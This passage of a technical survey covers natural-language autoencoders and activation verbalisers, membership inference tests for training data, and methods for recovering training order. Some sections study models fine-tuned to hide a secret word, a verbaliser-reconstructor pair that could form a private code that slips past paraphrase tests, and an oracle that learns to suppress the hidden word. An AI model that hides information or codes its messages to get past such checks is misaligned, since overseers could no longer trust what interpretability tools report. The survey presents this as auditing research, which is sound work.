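where $h$ is the state, scaled to length 1, $z$ is the description and $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's output.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average state. Always outputting the average gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. For example, if states lie at an average squared distance of 0.8 from $\bar{h}$ and the reconstructions miss by 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

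Plain copies of the model make a poor starting point, because the verbaliser has never had a hidden state as an input token and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began with supervised training. Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text, each cut off at a random point, and listed the features that a language model would probably use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from the states at the cut-off points, and the reconstructor learned to produce the states from the summaries. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Claude wrote the summaries from the text alone, so at this stage the verbaliser was learning to imitate another model's guesses.

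The next stage uses reinforcement learning because, as in the retrodictor proposal, gradients don't pass through a choice of words. For the open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each state, the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector, and descriptions with smaller errors get higher rewards. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions by ordinary regression, and a penalty keeps the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting style. The finished autoencoders had an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

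The two networks could in principle develop a private code. To test for one, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French before reconstruction. The FVE dropped only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

Another shortcut is to quote the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B that received only the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description. Its FVE was 0.64, as high as that of some finished autoencoders. A high FVE therefore doesn't prove that the descriptions contain anything beyond the recent text. In practice, their standard autoencoder quoted only 2.8 consecutive tokens on average, while a variant that received the states from 12 positions quoted 11.2.

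### How often the descriptions are false

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example. The source text says that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that his real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbaliser's description gets the subject of the sentence right but every name wrong, giving his real name as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

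Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same pattern in their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6. They used another model to check each claim against the text. The text supported about 64% of claims about its themes, but only 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. The false claims were usually close to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for instance, the verbaliser named a real chronicle of the Joseon dynasty that the passage didn't mention.

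More training doesn't fix this. In the Claude autoencoders, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as reconstruction improved. When Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three smaller open models, the share of claims that the text contradicted or didn't support rose by as much as 11 percentage points. They also report strong correlations between reconstruction and confabulation (0.78 to 0.96), but the index they use also counts bad writing. In the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models, between 76% and 93% of claims were contradicted or unsupported. This category is broader than confabulation because an unsupported claim may still be true.

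The same descriptions were still informative. A separate model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a mostly false description can lead back to the right vector because reconstruction only tests whether the description contains enough to identify the state. Suppose the verbaliser writes "Berkeley" whenever the text is about an event at an American university. The reconstructor learns what "Berkeley" stands for and rebuilds the vector well, even if the event was at Cornell. A code like this would also survive paraphrasing and translation into French, so the tests for private codes would probably not detect it.

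An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, which Lek and colleagues cite, supports this argument. The researchers started one autoencoder from summaries that Claude had deliberately made false and another from normal summaries. After training, the first had an FVE of 0.68 and the second 0.70, but only 0.7% of the first one's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's. The two FVEs may be close partly because even the false summaries usually quoted the last token correctly, and what a description says about the last token seems to matter most for reconstruction. Reinforcement learning removed irrelevant material more easily. When the starting summaries all ended with a sentence about destroying Carthage, that sentence disappeared within 100 steps.

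### Training verbalisers to make fewer false claims

One way to reduce false claims is to penalise them during training. Bazzani and Mossing had Claude Opus 4.8 check each description against the text and the model's likely continuations, and added the resulting score to the reward. Doing this throughout training made the verbaliser vague. For a notice about a Korean language event at Cornell, the ordinary verbaliser wrote about student clubs at Berkeley and Loyola, while the penalised one wrote of a "likely university setting". Using the extra reward only for the last 50 steps made the claims more accurate with little added vagueness. The main drawback was that the verbaliser became less likely to mention a concept that the researchers had injected into the state.

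Lek and colleagues instead changed the reconstruction task. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives a noisy copy of the state as well as the description, and uses the description to remove the noise. Suppose a state can point left, right, up or down with equal probability. The description "horizontal" rules out two of these directions, but it doesn't help a reconstructor that must output a single vector from the description alone, because left and right average to zero, as do all four directions. If the reconstructor also has a noisy copy that points between right and up, "horizontal" shows that the state points right, and the verbaliser earns a reward for writing it.

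| Contradicted or unsupported claims (%) | Released by Anthropic | Standard method, repeated | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions stayed about as useful for answering questions. But in every model, most claims still had no support in the text, so a reader would have to be nearly as suspicious of them as before.

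Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, use a two-stage method. An inverter, similar to the one in their earlier work, first turns the last hidden state into text without access to the question. A separate model then answers the question from that text alone, so an investigator can read what the answer is based on. In a test with 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, the two-stage method invented a wrong patient name in 10% of cases, compared with 87% to 99% for verbalisers trained to answer questions directly.

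But it gave the correct name in only 3% of cases, so it mostly avoided errors by leaving names out. It identified the patient's sex correctly 70% of the time, no better than a model with no information about the patient. The low rate of invented names appears to come from the two-stage design, because the rate was already 6% before Zhao and colleagues trained the inverter further by rewarding better reconstructions. This extra training raised the average score for recovering the gist and details of ordinary short texts. One small inverter reached 0.624, compared with 0.492 for the best direct method. But the model that assigned these scores also supplied the rewards in training, which may have inflated the scores.

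### A procedure for reading descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that true claims are more likely than false ones to appear in the descriptions of several nearby positions. They ran their autoencoder on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token had already appeared at the earlier ones. Together with the difference between themes and details, this suggests a way to work:

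1. Generate descriptions for about ten neighbouring positions, rather than relying on one.
2. Break them into single claims, and sort these into themes, names and exact details.
3. Count the positions at which each claim appears. A theme that keeps coming back is a reasonable working hypothesis, while a name or number that appears once is worth very little.
4. Check claims about the input against the text. If the text is lost, write candidate texts that fit the recurring claims and put them through the re-run check.
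5. Test claims about what the model was thinking by some method that doesn't involve the verbaliser, such as changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose a verbaliser describes the states at ten positions in an email. Nine descriptions mention a change of schedule, four mention Friday, and one mentions a Dr Patel. The investigator can treat the change of schedule as likely, try Friday in candidate texts, and ignore Dr Patel unless the name turns up elsewhere. The ten descriptions are not independent evidence, though, because neighbouring states contain much of the same information and the verbaliser can repeat the same mistake.

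The reconstructor is not much help in identifying false claims in a description. Deleting a true claim harms reconstruction more on average than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy to determine whether any single claim is true.

The wording of a question can suggest an answer to an oracle, so "What day is the meeting?" is safer than "Is the meeting on Friday?" It's also best to ask the question in several ways, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings moved their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points in either direction.

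### Whether the hidden state was needed

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) raise a more basic objection. They used six sets of questions from earlier tests of verbalisers, such as which currency is used in a country mentioned in the text. They put these questions to a verbaliser trained with LatentQA and to Patchscopes, which transplants a hidden state into another prompt without any training. For comparison, they gave an ordinary copy of the same model the original text and the question, but no hidden states.

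| Average accuracy | Llama-3.1-8B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA verbaliser | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

The LatentQA verbaliser beat the text-only model on some of the sets, such as the two about athletes, but it had no advantage overall. Li and colleagues also trained an inverter to recover the text from the states, then gave an ordinary Llama only the recovered text. Its average over the six sets was again 0.64. A verbaliser could therefore pass these tests by working out what the text said and answering from general knowledge.

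To test whether the verbalisers were using their own knowledge or the target model's, Li and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people. The 100 people in Karvonen and colleagues' experiment come from a copy of this test. When the attributes fitted common associations with the names, the LatentQA verbaliser named the country of origin correctly 72% of the time. Shuffling the attributes among the people reduced this to 3%. With made-up countries, foods and sports, both verbalisers scored zero on all six attributes, although the target model had learned them.

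Li and colleagues then reversed the arrangement, so that the verbaliser had learned the made-up facts and the target model had not. The LatentQA verbaliser gave the "right" answer in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but they can't have come from the target's states.

This objection applies more to some verbalisers than to others. Karvonen and colleagues also used shuffled attributes, and their more broadly trained oracles got 14% right, so some knowledge does seem to get through. Li and colleagues didn't test autoencoders, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a model given the full input would probably do well on all the tests they used to track their autoencoders' progress.

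### Claims about the input and claims about thinking

A verbaliser that merely recovers the input is still useful to someone who wants to know what the user typed. Li and colleagues' inverter results are encouraging for this purpose because they show how much of the text the states preserve. But the verbaliser may still fill gaps from its own knowledge, for example by assuming that a person with a Portuguese name is Portuguese. The investigator can catch such errors by finding the text or by running a candidate text through the model.

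Claims about the model's thinking are much harder to defend. Suppose a description states that the model suspects it is being tested. The verbaliser may have decoded that suspicion from the hidden state. Or it may have recovered the gist of a contrived-looking prompt and predicted how a model would interpret it, which is close to what its initial supervised training teaches it to do. Either process could produce the same description, and there is no record of the model's thoughts to check it against.

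Better evidence comes from changing the state and watching what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, with a system prompt that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. They took the description of the model's state at one token in the system prompt, changed "reward" to "penalty", turned both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the state at that token alone. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random change of the same kind. A reader who has only the text can't do this, and the edit didn't mention odd numbers, so the words seem to correspond to something the model uses. But the setting was fragile, and the experiment did not seem to replicate on the public version of the model.

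Bazzani and Mossing offer a partial reply to Li and colleagues. They asked Qwen3-8B to guess an author's age group, an author's native language or when a book was written. For almost all of the 32 wordings they tried, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own hidden states than when it read the text. The states appear to hold information that the model uses for prediction but doesn't report when asked. A fairer comparison would have given the text to a copy of Qwen fine-tuned on the same summaries as the verbaliser, since that training may itself teach a model to notice such traits. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so an investigator who has the text may do better to give it to a stronger model.

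Bazzani and Mossing also report that other researchers found several tools that read hidden states, including autoencoders, to be no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. In Bazzani and Mossing's own tests, the ability to show whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer stopped improving after the first 100 training steps. They suggest that the states may contain little information about what the model would have done under other conditions.

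### Blind spots

A verbaliser can also fail to mention something that is plainly in the activation. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to each hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", then trained a separate oracle on the states of each version. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was the worst at finding "leaf", although one would expect it to be the best.

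The differences between oracles were clearest for models that gave hints and were fine-tuned only on Taboo games. For these models, an oracle trained on the original Qwen named the hidden word 94% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different hidden word and 35% for the oracle trained on the model's own word. The differences were smaller for models that refused to discuss the secret, and every oracle did worse on them.

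The missing word was still present in the oracle's hidden states, where a linear probe could identify it. The oracle suppressed the word in its middle and later layers, while turning what it had read into an answer. It probably learned to leave out "leaf" because the word was in the background of every training example but hardly ever part of the correct answer.

An oracle trained on the suspect model may therefore be worse than one trained on the original. The absence of something from an oracle's description is also weak evidence that the state doesn't contain it. A probe for the suspected word is a useful second check, but the investigator has to know which word to look for.

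Comparing two models avoids that requirement. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's states from those of the Taboo version and had an autoencoder describe the difference. This recovered the secret word for most of the models, and training the autoencoder further on such differences improved its results on models it had not seen.

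## Testing whether a text was in the training data

The methods described so far recover what a model read in one session. Membership inference tests whether the developer trained the model on a text the investigator already has. The investigator might be a novelist with a copyright claim, or a researcher who suspects that a model did well on an exam because the questions were in its training data.

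### The score, the threshold and the errors

A membership test scores a text and classifies it as training data if the score is above a threshold. *In-Context Probing for Membership Inference in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Lu, Chi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual evaluation as a game. A challenger trains a model, then flips a coin to decide whether to give the tester a text from the training set (a member) or one from a held-out set (a non-member). The tester has to guess which it is.

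The null hypothesis is that the developer trained the model without the text, and a false positive is a positive result when this hypothesis is true. Lowering the score threshold catches more members but also produces more false positives. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUROC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. But a test with a decent AUROC may still be unable to identify any single member with confidence. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argued for reporting the share of members caught at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. Most earlier attacks did poorly by that standard.

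The oldest score for language models is the loss, the average of $-\log p$ over the tokens, where $p is the probability the model gave to each one. Training on a text lowers its loss, but the loss also depends on how predictable the text is. A nursery rhyme has a lower loss than a page of chemistry in almost any model. Later scores try to correct for this. The zlib score, from 2021, divides the loss by the compressed size of the text, and Min-K%, from 2023, uses only the least likely tokens.

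These scores compare the text with other texts in the same model. *Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (2021) distinguishes this from comparing the same text across different models, some of them trained without it. The second comparison comes much closer to testing the null hypothesis that the text was not in the training data, because it holds the text's difficulty constant.

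Carlini and colleagues built their likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, on that idea. The tester trains several models with the text and several without it, fits a bell curve to the scores of each group, and calculates

$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\text{score} \mid \text{trained with the text})}{p(\text{score} \mid \text{trained without it})}$$

Suppose a text's loss averages 3.00 in models trained without it and 2.95 in models trained with it, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in both groups. The suspect model's loss is 2.90, which is two standard deviations below the first average and one below the second, so $\Lambda = e^{-0.5}/e^{-2} \approx 4.5$. The observed loss is 4.5 times as likely if the text was in the training data. A version of the test that takes less compute uses only models trained without the text.

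### What a positive result is worth

The reliability of a positive result also depends on the proportion of candidates that are members. Suppose an investigator has 10,000 candidate texts, 100 of which were in the training data, and the test catches 20% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 20 of the 100 members and 99 of the 9,900 non-members. Of the 119 flagged texts, 20 are members, so a positive result is right about 17% of the time.

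The same calculation can be done in odds. Before the test, the odds of membership are 1 to 99. A positive result multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates, 20% over 1%, which gives 20 to 99. If the catch rate stayed the same, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.02% for a positive result to be right 90% of the time. A rate that low is also difficult to measure, because 10,000 known non-members would produce only about two errors.

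*Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) describes a way to limit the share of flagged texts that were not in the training data. The method measures how well each candidate text fits the pattern of known non-members, then adjusts the results for the number of candidates before deciding which to flag.

### Dates and styles

Outsiders rarely know what is in a training set, so researchers have often inferred membership from dates. WikiMIA, a popular benchmark, treats Wikipedia text from before 2017 as members and text from after 2023 as non-members. The two groups also differ in topic and vocabulary, and a text about an event in 2023 is easy to recognise as new. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, describes an experiment by Das and colleagues in which a classifier got a high AUROC on WikiMIA without using the language model.

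In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is public, to measure how much this matters. They chose members and non-members with similar word frequencies and, where they could, similar dates and quality. A classifier that saw only the words in each text had an average AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance, so the matching worked. They then replaced the members with a random selection from the training data. On one collection of mathematics web pages, this raised the AUROC of the ordinary loss score by 0.29 and lowered that of the zlib score by 0.31. An unmatched benchmark can therefore make a test look better or worse than it is, and nobody can tell in advance which.

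### How strong the tests are on matched texts

On the matched texts, the simple zlib score tied for best of 18 tests, with an average AUROC of 0.68. Results varied widely with the kind of text. Several tests were nearly perfect for the largest model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but performance was close to chance on conversations from the last stages of training.

More computation doesn't make membership inference much more accurate. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) ran LiRA with many reference models, and the attack's AUROC stayed below 0.7 for every size of model trained on its data once.

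The best evidence comes from Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues' *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026). They paired documents of similar length and difficulty and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training data. They then repeated a 50-billion-token stage of training on the 1-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The original run served as the reference. It used the same data in the same order except for the inserted documents, which made it a better reference than any real investigator would have.

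Training once on a document raised the probabilities of its tokens by about 2% more than those of its paired document. The difference was in the expected direction in 85% of pairs, so the effect is real. But it varied so much between documents that the AUROC was only 0.767, and the test caught 3.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. A positive result would be right 79% of the time if half the candidates were members, but less than 1% of the time if 0.2% were. Dividing each score by its estimated error raised the share of members caught to 8.8%.

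Without a reference model, the loss score had an AUROC of 0.519, and the best alternative reached 0.566. A model trained on the same data in a different order was nearly as good a reference as the exact one (0.745), but an earlier checkpoint of the same model was much worse (0.603).

The test detected some kinds of text more easily than others. With a threshold set separately for each source, it caught 52% of posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, but only 5.5% of scientific papers. The catch rate for papers rose with repetition, from 6% after one copy to 14% after two, 41% after four and 79% after eight, though each of the larger figures is based on only about 100 pairs. About 89% of the average effect remained after later fine-tuning, but the AUROC fell to 0.697.

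Tests are also much stronger on models fine-tuned on small private datasets. Lu and colleagues put a few similar examples before a text and measure how much they improve the model's predictions. The examples help little if the text was in the training set, because training has already made most of the possible improvement. On a model fine-tuned on medical conversations, the test's AUROC was 0.942. On news summaries, it identified 51.8% of training texts at a false-positive rate of 1%.

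### What hidden states add

All these tests use only the model's outputs. An investigator with the weights can also run the text through the model and examine the hidden states, which might contain traces of training that the output probabilities don't show.

Dai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representation to Readout*, trained a linear probe on each layer to separate members from non-members. As controls, they trained a text-only classifier on word frequencies and surface statistics, without hidden states, and retrained the probes on shuffled labels, which should reduce their performance to chance. On Qwen2-7B, the best probe, at around layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.78, well above the text-only baseline.

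The texts came from WikiMIA-2024-Hard, a dataset that *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduced to reduce the date problem. The members are summaries of Wikipedia articles as they stood at the end of 2016, and the non-members are versions of the same summaries from 2024 or later. This keeps the topic constant, but every non-member is still newer than every member. An updated summary may mention a death, a new album or a lost election. A word-counting baseline would miss much of this, but a language model's hidden states represent it well. The shuffled labels can't separate date from membership, because shuffling breaks the link with both. A better control would repeat the probe on a model trained on both versions or on neither. If the AUROC stayed near 0.78, the probe would be detecting dates.

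Dai and colleagues also tested Tulu3, an open model with a public list of fine-tuning data, on two sets in which members and non-members came from the same source. Their probe's AUROC was 0.553 on Aya, a collection of instructions in many languages, and 0.605 on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Output scores did about as well. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (Yin, Morris and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.620 on Aya and 0.518 on WildChat for plain loss, and 0.680 and 0.662 for loss compared with a reference model. The two groups may have drawn different samples, but there is little sign here that a probe adds much.

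Braun reaches a similar view. An earlier probe by Liu and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.698 on WikiMIA. It had an AUROC of only 0.540 and 0.519 on models that researchers had deliberately trained on one or two copies of some exam questions and not on others. Braun's stricter procedure reads the model's internal state before the answer appears, so the probe can't simply detect whether the model gets the question right. None of the tests on real models found contamination. One result looked significant at $p = 0.0075$, but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once Braun included the uncertainty in the correction for differences between the texts.

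### Information in the state and information the model uses

Dai and colleagues went on to ask whether training changes what a hidden state contains or only what the model does with it. They measured how well one can predict the next token of a text from its hidden state at layer $\ell$, in two ways:

$$D(\ell) = L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{probe}}(\ell), \qquad U(\ell) = L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{model}}(\ell)$$

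$L_{\text{null}}$ is the loss from guessing by overall token frequency, $L_{\text{probe}}$ is the loss of a linear probe trained on a given layer, and $L_{\text{model}}$ is the loss from applying the model's own output matrix directly to that layer. The information a probe can decode is $D = L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{probe}}$, and the information the model uses is $U = L_{\text{null}} - L_{\text{model}}$. If the three losses are 6, 3 and 4.5, then $D$ is 3 and $U$ is 1.5, so the model uses half of the decodable information at that layer.

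Neither $D$ nor $U$ directly measures membership, so Dai and colleagues trained the model further and compared how much each changed for members and for non-members. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict the text itself, increased both $D$ and $U$ more for members than for non-members, and the difference grew with each pass through the data.

Reinforcement learning had a different effect. In one experiment, rewarding the model for reproducing the candidate text reduced $U$ for all texts, but less for members, while $D$ showed no comparable difference. The extra training seems to have changed how the model used information about members that was already in its states.

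Dai and colleagues tested whether they could identify the problems used in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a common way to improve mathematical reasoning. In this method, the model writes its own solutions and gets a reward when the final answer is right, so it never trains on the reference solution. They used 64 maths problems for training and held back another 64.

| Training of Qwen2-7B on the members | AUROC of the loss score |
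|---|---|
| None | 0.491 |
| Supervised, one pass | 0.661 |
| Supervised, two passes | 0.908 |
| Verifiable rewards, matched to two passes | 0.494 |

The rewards raised the loss on the reference solutions by about 0.56 in both groups. Only accuracy showed a sign of membership, rising from 14.1% to 17.0% on the members and falling from 13.2% to 8.8% on the others. The fall accounts for more of that gap than the rise, and 64 problems is a small sample. Still, a low score on a likelihood test is no evidence that a developer kept an exam out of this kind of training.

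### Attention, gradients and active reconstruction

Other tests use more of the model's internals, and some have much higher reported scores. *AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) measures how the model's attention proportions change from layer to layer. It also measures how they shift after dropping or replacing a few tokens or adding an unrelated passage in front of the text. A small network learns from labelled examples which patterns go with texts that were in the training data.

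*G-Drift MIA* (Ranjan, Grover and colleagues, 2026) takes one gradient step that makes the model slightly worse at the text, then measures how far the model's hidden state and output scores move. A simple classifier combines seven such measurements from before and after the step.

Yin and colleagues train the model to reconstruct each candidate text from its beginning, rewarding continuations that resemble the true ending or the endings of other candidates. After this training, texts that were in the original training data should be easier to reconstruct. One version, ADRA+, adjusts the reward according to how likely the text seemed beforehand to have been in the original data.

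| Test | Texts | AUROC | Plain loss or perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | WikiMIA, split by date | 0.996 | 0.68 |
| Attention | Code from GitHub | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Attention | General web pages | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Gradient | WikiMIA questions, fine-tuned Llama | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| ADRA+ | Scientific papers, split by date | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| ADRA+ | Competition maths, split by year | 0.86 | 0.71 |
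| ADRA+ | Olympiad maths, split at random | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| ADRA+ | WikiMIA-2024-Hard | 0.61 | 0.46 |

(Perplexity is another way of expressing the loss, and ranks texts in the same order.)

The near-perfect attention score comes from the benchmark where a classifier with no access to the model also does well. On GitHub code, perplexity alone reached 0.88, which suggests that members and non-members were easy to tell apart there too. Zaree and colleagues found that removing duplicates from the training data barely affected their test, and they conclude that removing duplicates is a poor defence. The result may equally mean that the test wasn't detecting memorisation. Their explanation of why the test works is also inconsistent. In one passage they expect members' attention to shift more than non-members' when the text is changed, and in another they expect it to shift less.

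The gradient test has a different weakness. Ranjan and colleagues fine-tuned their models to memorise the members, and their non-members were questions about later events or questions with wrong answers. A model can give a wrong answer a low probability without having seen the question. The gradient step also contributed little, since removing all the measurements taken after it lowered the AUROC on Llama only from 0.96 to 0.95.

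Active reconstruction has the best support, because it improved on plain loss even with a random split. But it requires the model's weights and a round of reinforcement learning. On the randomly split olympiad problems, a simple comparison with a reference model did nearly as well, scoring 0.703 against 0.705 for active reconstruction.

### Whether a test can prove training

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) argues that to show a model was trained on a text, the owner must reject the null hypothesis that it wasn't, at a low false-positive rate. Estimating that rate requires knowing how the attack's score would be distributed if the developer had trained the model without the text. Researchers can find out by training such models in a laboratory, but a novelist with access to one commercial model can't. Scores for other books don't solve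 this, because the model might score the novelist's book differently even if it had never been trained on it.

Banaei and colleagues' experiment shows that a substitute comparison set can make the test fail badly. Training the model on some scientific papers also raised the log-probability of papers left out of training. The increase was 0.042 per token, larger than the 0.023 that came from training on the paper itself. When they compared 13 of the omitted papers with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. Adding more papers would have made this wrong result look more certain.

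Near copies of training texts cause similar errors. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found that tests often flag non-members that closely resemble a member. They imagine that if an auditor presented a positive result in court, the company could respond by showing how often the same test is wrong about similar records. When Yin and colleagues paraphrased the competition problems, ADRA+ scored about the same (0.862) as on the originals (0.859). They count a paraphrase as a member, which is reasonable for detecting a leaked exam but not for claiming that one particular document was in the training data.

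Randomisation answers the objection by supplying the missing distribution. Suppose an author writes ten pairs of similar articles, flips a coin for each pair, publishes one and keeps the other private. If nothing from the published articles reached the training data, each is as likely to score below its partner as above it. The chance that all ten published articles score higher than their partners is then $1/2^{10}$, or about 0.1%. This calculation needs no reference model or assumptions about the rest of the training data. A positive result doesn't show that the developer copied the author's own page, because the model may have trained on quotations elsewhere.

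Real effects are too small and variable to expect ten out of ten. Banaei and colleagues estimate that, with their nearly ideal reference, 13 pairs would be enough to detect training 80% of the time at a 5% false-positive rate. They would need 87 pairs with the earlier checkpoint as the reference. A publisher with a large archive could supply that many pairs, so a claim about a whole collection is far more realistic than one about a single article.

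A canary applies the same logic to one document. The owner generates, say, 1,000 random strings, picks one at random and hides it in the text before publication. If the developer didn't train on the text, the hidden string has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring highest. The test works better when the training data contains more copies, but a developer who filters out gibberish may remove the canary.

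Both methods require planning before publication. For exams that are already public, Braun describes a test by Oren and colleagues that uses the order of the questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model that has never trained on the file should not systematically assign it a higher probability than other orders. If an examiner compares the published order with 99 random ones, there is a 1 in 100 chance that such a model will assign the published order the highest probability by luck. The test can't detect questions that reached the training data one at a time or in a different order.

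## Finding out what a model was trained on, and in what order

A membership test only works on a text that the tester already has. Someone who downloads an undocumented model, or who suspects that a competitor's chatbot is a copy of their own, wants to know where the model came from and what its developer trained it on, in what proportions and in what order. The weights aren't always enough to determine this, since different batches of data can produce identical weights. Fine-tuning data is a more promising target than the original training data because the weights have plenty of room for information about it. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* that a model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes, while its fine-tuning data may come to less than 1 gigabyte.

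What an investigator can find out depends on what they already have. In the table, the base model is the version from before fine-tuning.

| Question | What the investigator needs | Largest model tested (parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts did the model learn first? | The model, and some facts from known stages of its training | 8 billion |
| Does this model descend from that one? | The original's training data in order, and access to the suspect model or its text | 12 billion |
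| What was the fine-tuning about? | The weights of the base and fine-tuned models | 32 billion |
| In what proportions did the developer mix the data? | Both sets of weights, and labelled samples of every candidate category | About 0.1 billion |
| Which public texts would have a similar effect? | Both sets of weights, and a large collection of text | 3 billion |
| What would this dataset teach a model? | The dataset, and the model before training | 8 billion |
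| What language did a small network learn? | Its weights | 7 million |

Only one of these methods, a version of the descent test, needs checkpoints, which are copies of a model that the developer saved during training.

### Which facts came first

Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in Memory*, trained models on data in a known order. They took questions and answers about 16,000 famous people and replaced each name with a random alias such as "sjdhf", so that the model couldn't use what it had already learned about the person. They then divided the people into six groups and fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on one group after another, with five passes through each.

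Afterwards, they asked the model a kind of question that it had not seen during fine-tuning, such as what "sjdhf" means, and saved the hidden state at the last token of the question. The average of these states over all the people in a group is the group's centroid. The six groups give six centroids, $c_1$ to $c_6$. To get a timeline, the researchers subtracted the last centroid from the first and measured how far each group lies along the resulting direction:

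$$\text{position}_i = \frac{c_i \cdot a}{\lVert a \rVert}, \qquad a = \text{average of } (c_1 - c_6)$$

The average covers several question wordings and two separately trained models. This construction nearly guarantees that the first and last groups end up at opposite ends, but the four groups in between also fell in training order. The same direction put all six groups in order in two further models that were not used to choose it. Even the difference between the last two groups, $c_5 - c_6$, was enough to order the four earlier ones.

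Ordering averages over thousands of people is much easier than dating what the model knows about one person. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tried the harder task by training a linear probe on 80% of the people in two groups and testing it on the rest. The probe could tell the first group from the last with more than 90% accuracy, but it was less accurate on neighbouring groups, especially the oldest.

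The probe's accuracy fell to 50%, the level of guessing, in each of three control experiments, where the researchers mixed all six groups together from the start of fine-tuning, used a model without fine-tuning, or shuffled the probe's labels. To test whether the probe was simply detecting that the model is more confident about recent material, they selected people from an early and a late group so that the two sets matched on seven statistics of the model's output scores, including its confidence. At most token positions, this lowered the probe's accuracy no more than removing the same number of people at random. Matching on six statistics of the hidden states, such as their length, gave a similar result. However, measures of how varied the model's continuations were accounted for several percentage points of accuracy, so confidence may be part of the explanation but not all of it.

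It is less clear what the direction measures. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues fine-tuned the model again on one of the earlier groups, that group moved to the recent end, which suggests that the last exposure matters more than the first. But some of the other groups also changed places. A group that got 15 passes instead of five moved further towards the recent end, so the amount of training matters too. The researchers expect that an old group with a lot of training could appear more recent than a newer one with little.

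In another test, they trained the model for 30 more passes on all six groups mixed together. By then the model had seen every group equally recently, yet the probe still distinguished the first group from the last with about 63% accuracy. In a version with more natural aliases, such as "prickly cyan mouse", accuracy fell from about 80% to 60%. Recency can't be the whole explanation either, and they leave the question open. An investigator can use the result as a rough ranking, but not as a date.

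The method also works better for subjects than for individual texts. In a separate experiment, the model learned about every person in both training stages, but from different questions in each. A probe was correct only about 60% of the time when identifying which stage a question came from, and mixed training removed even this signal.

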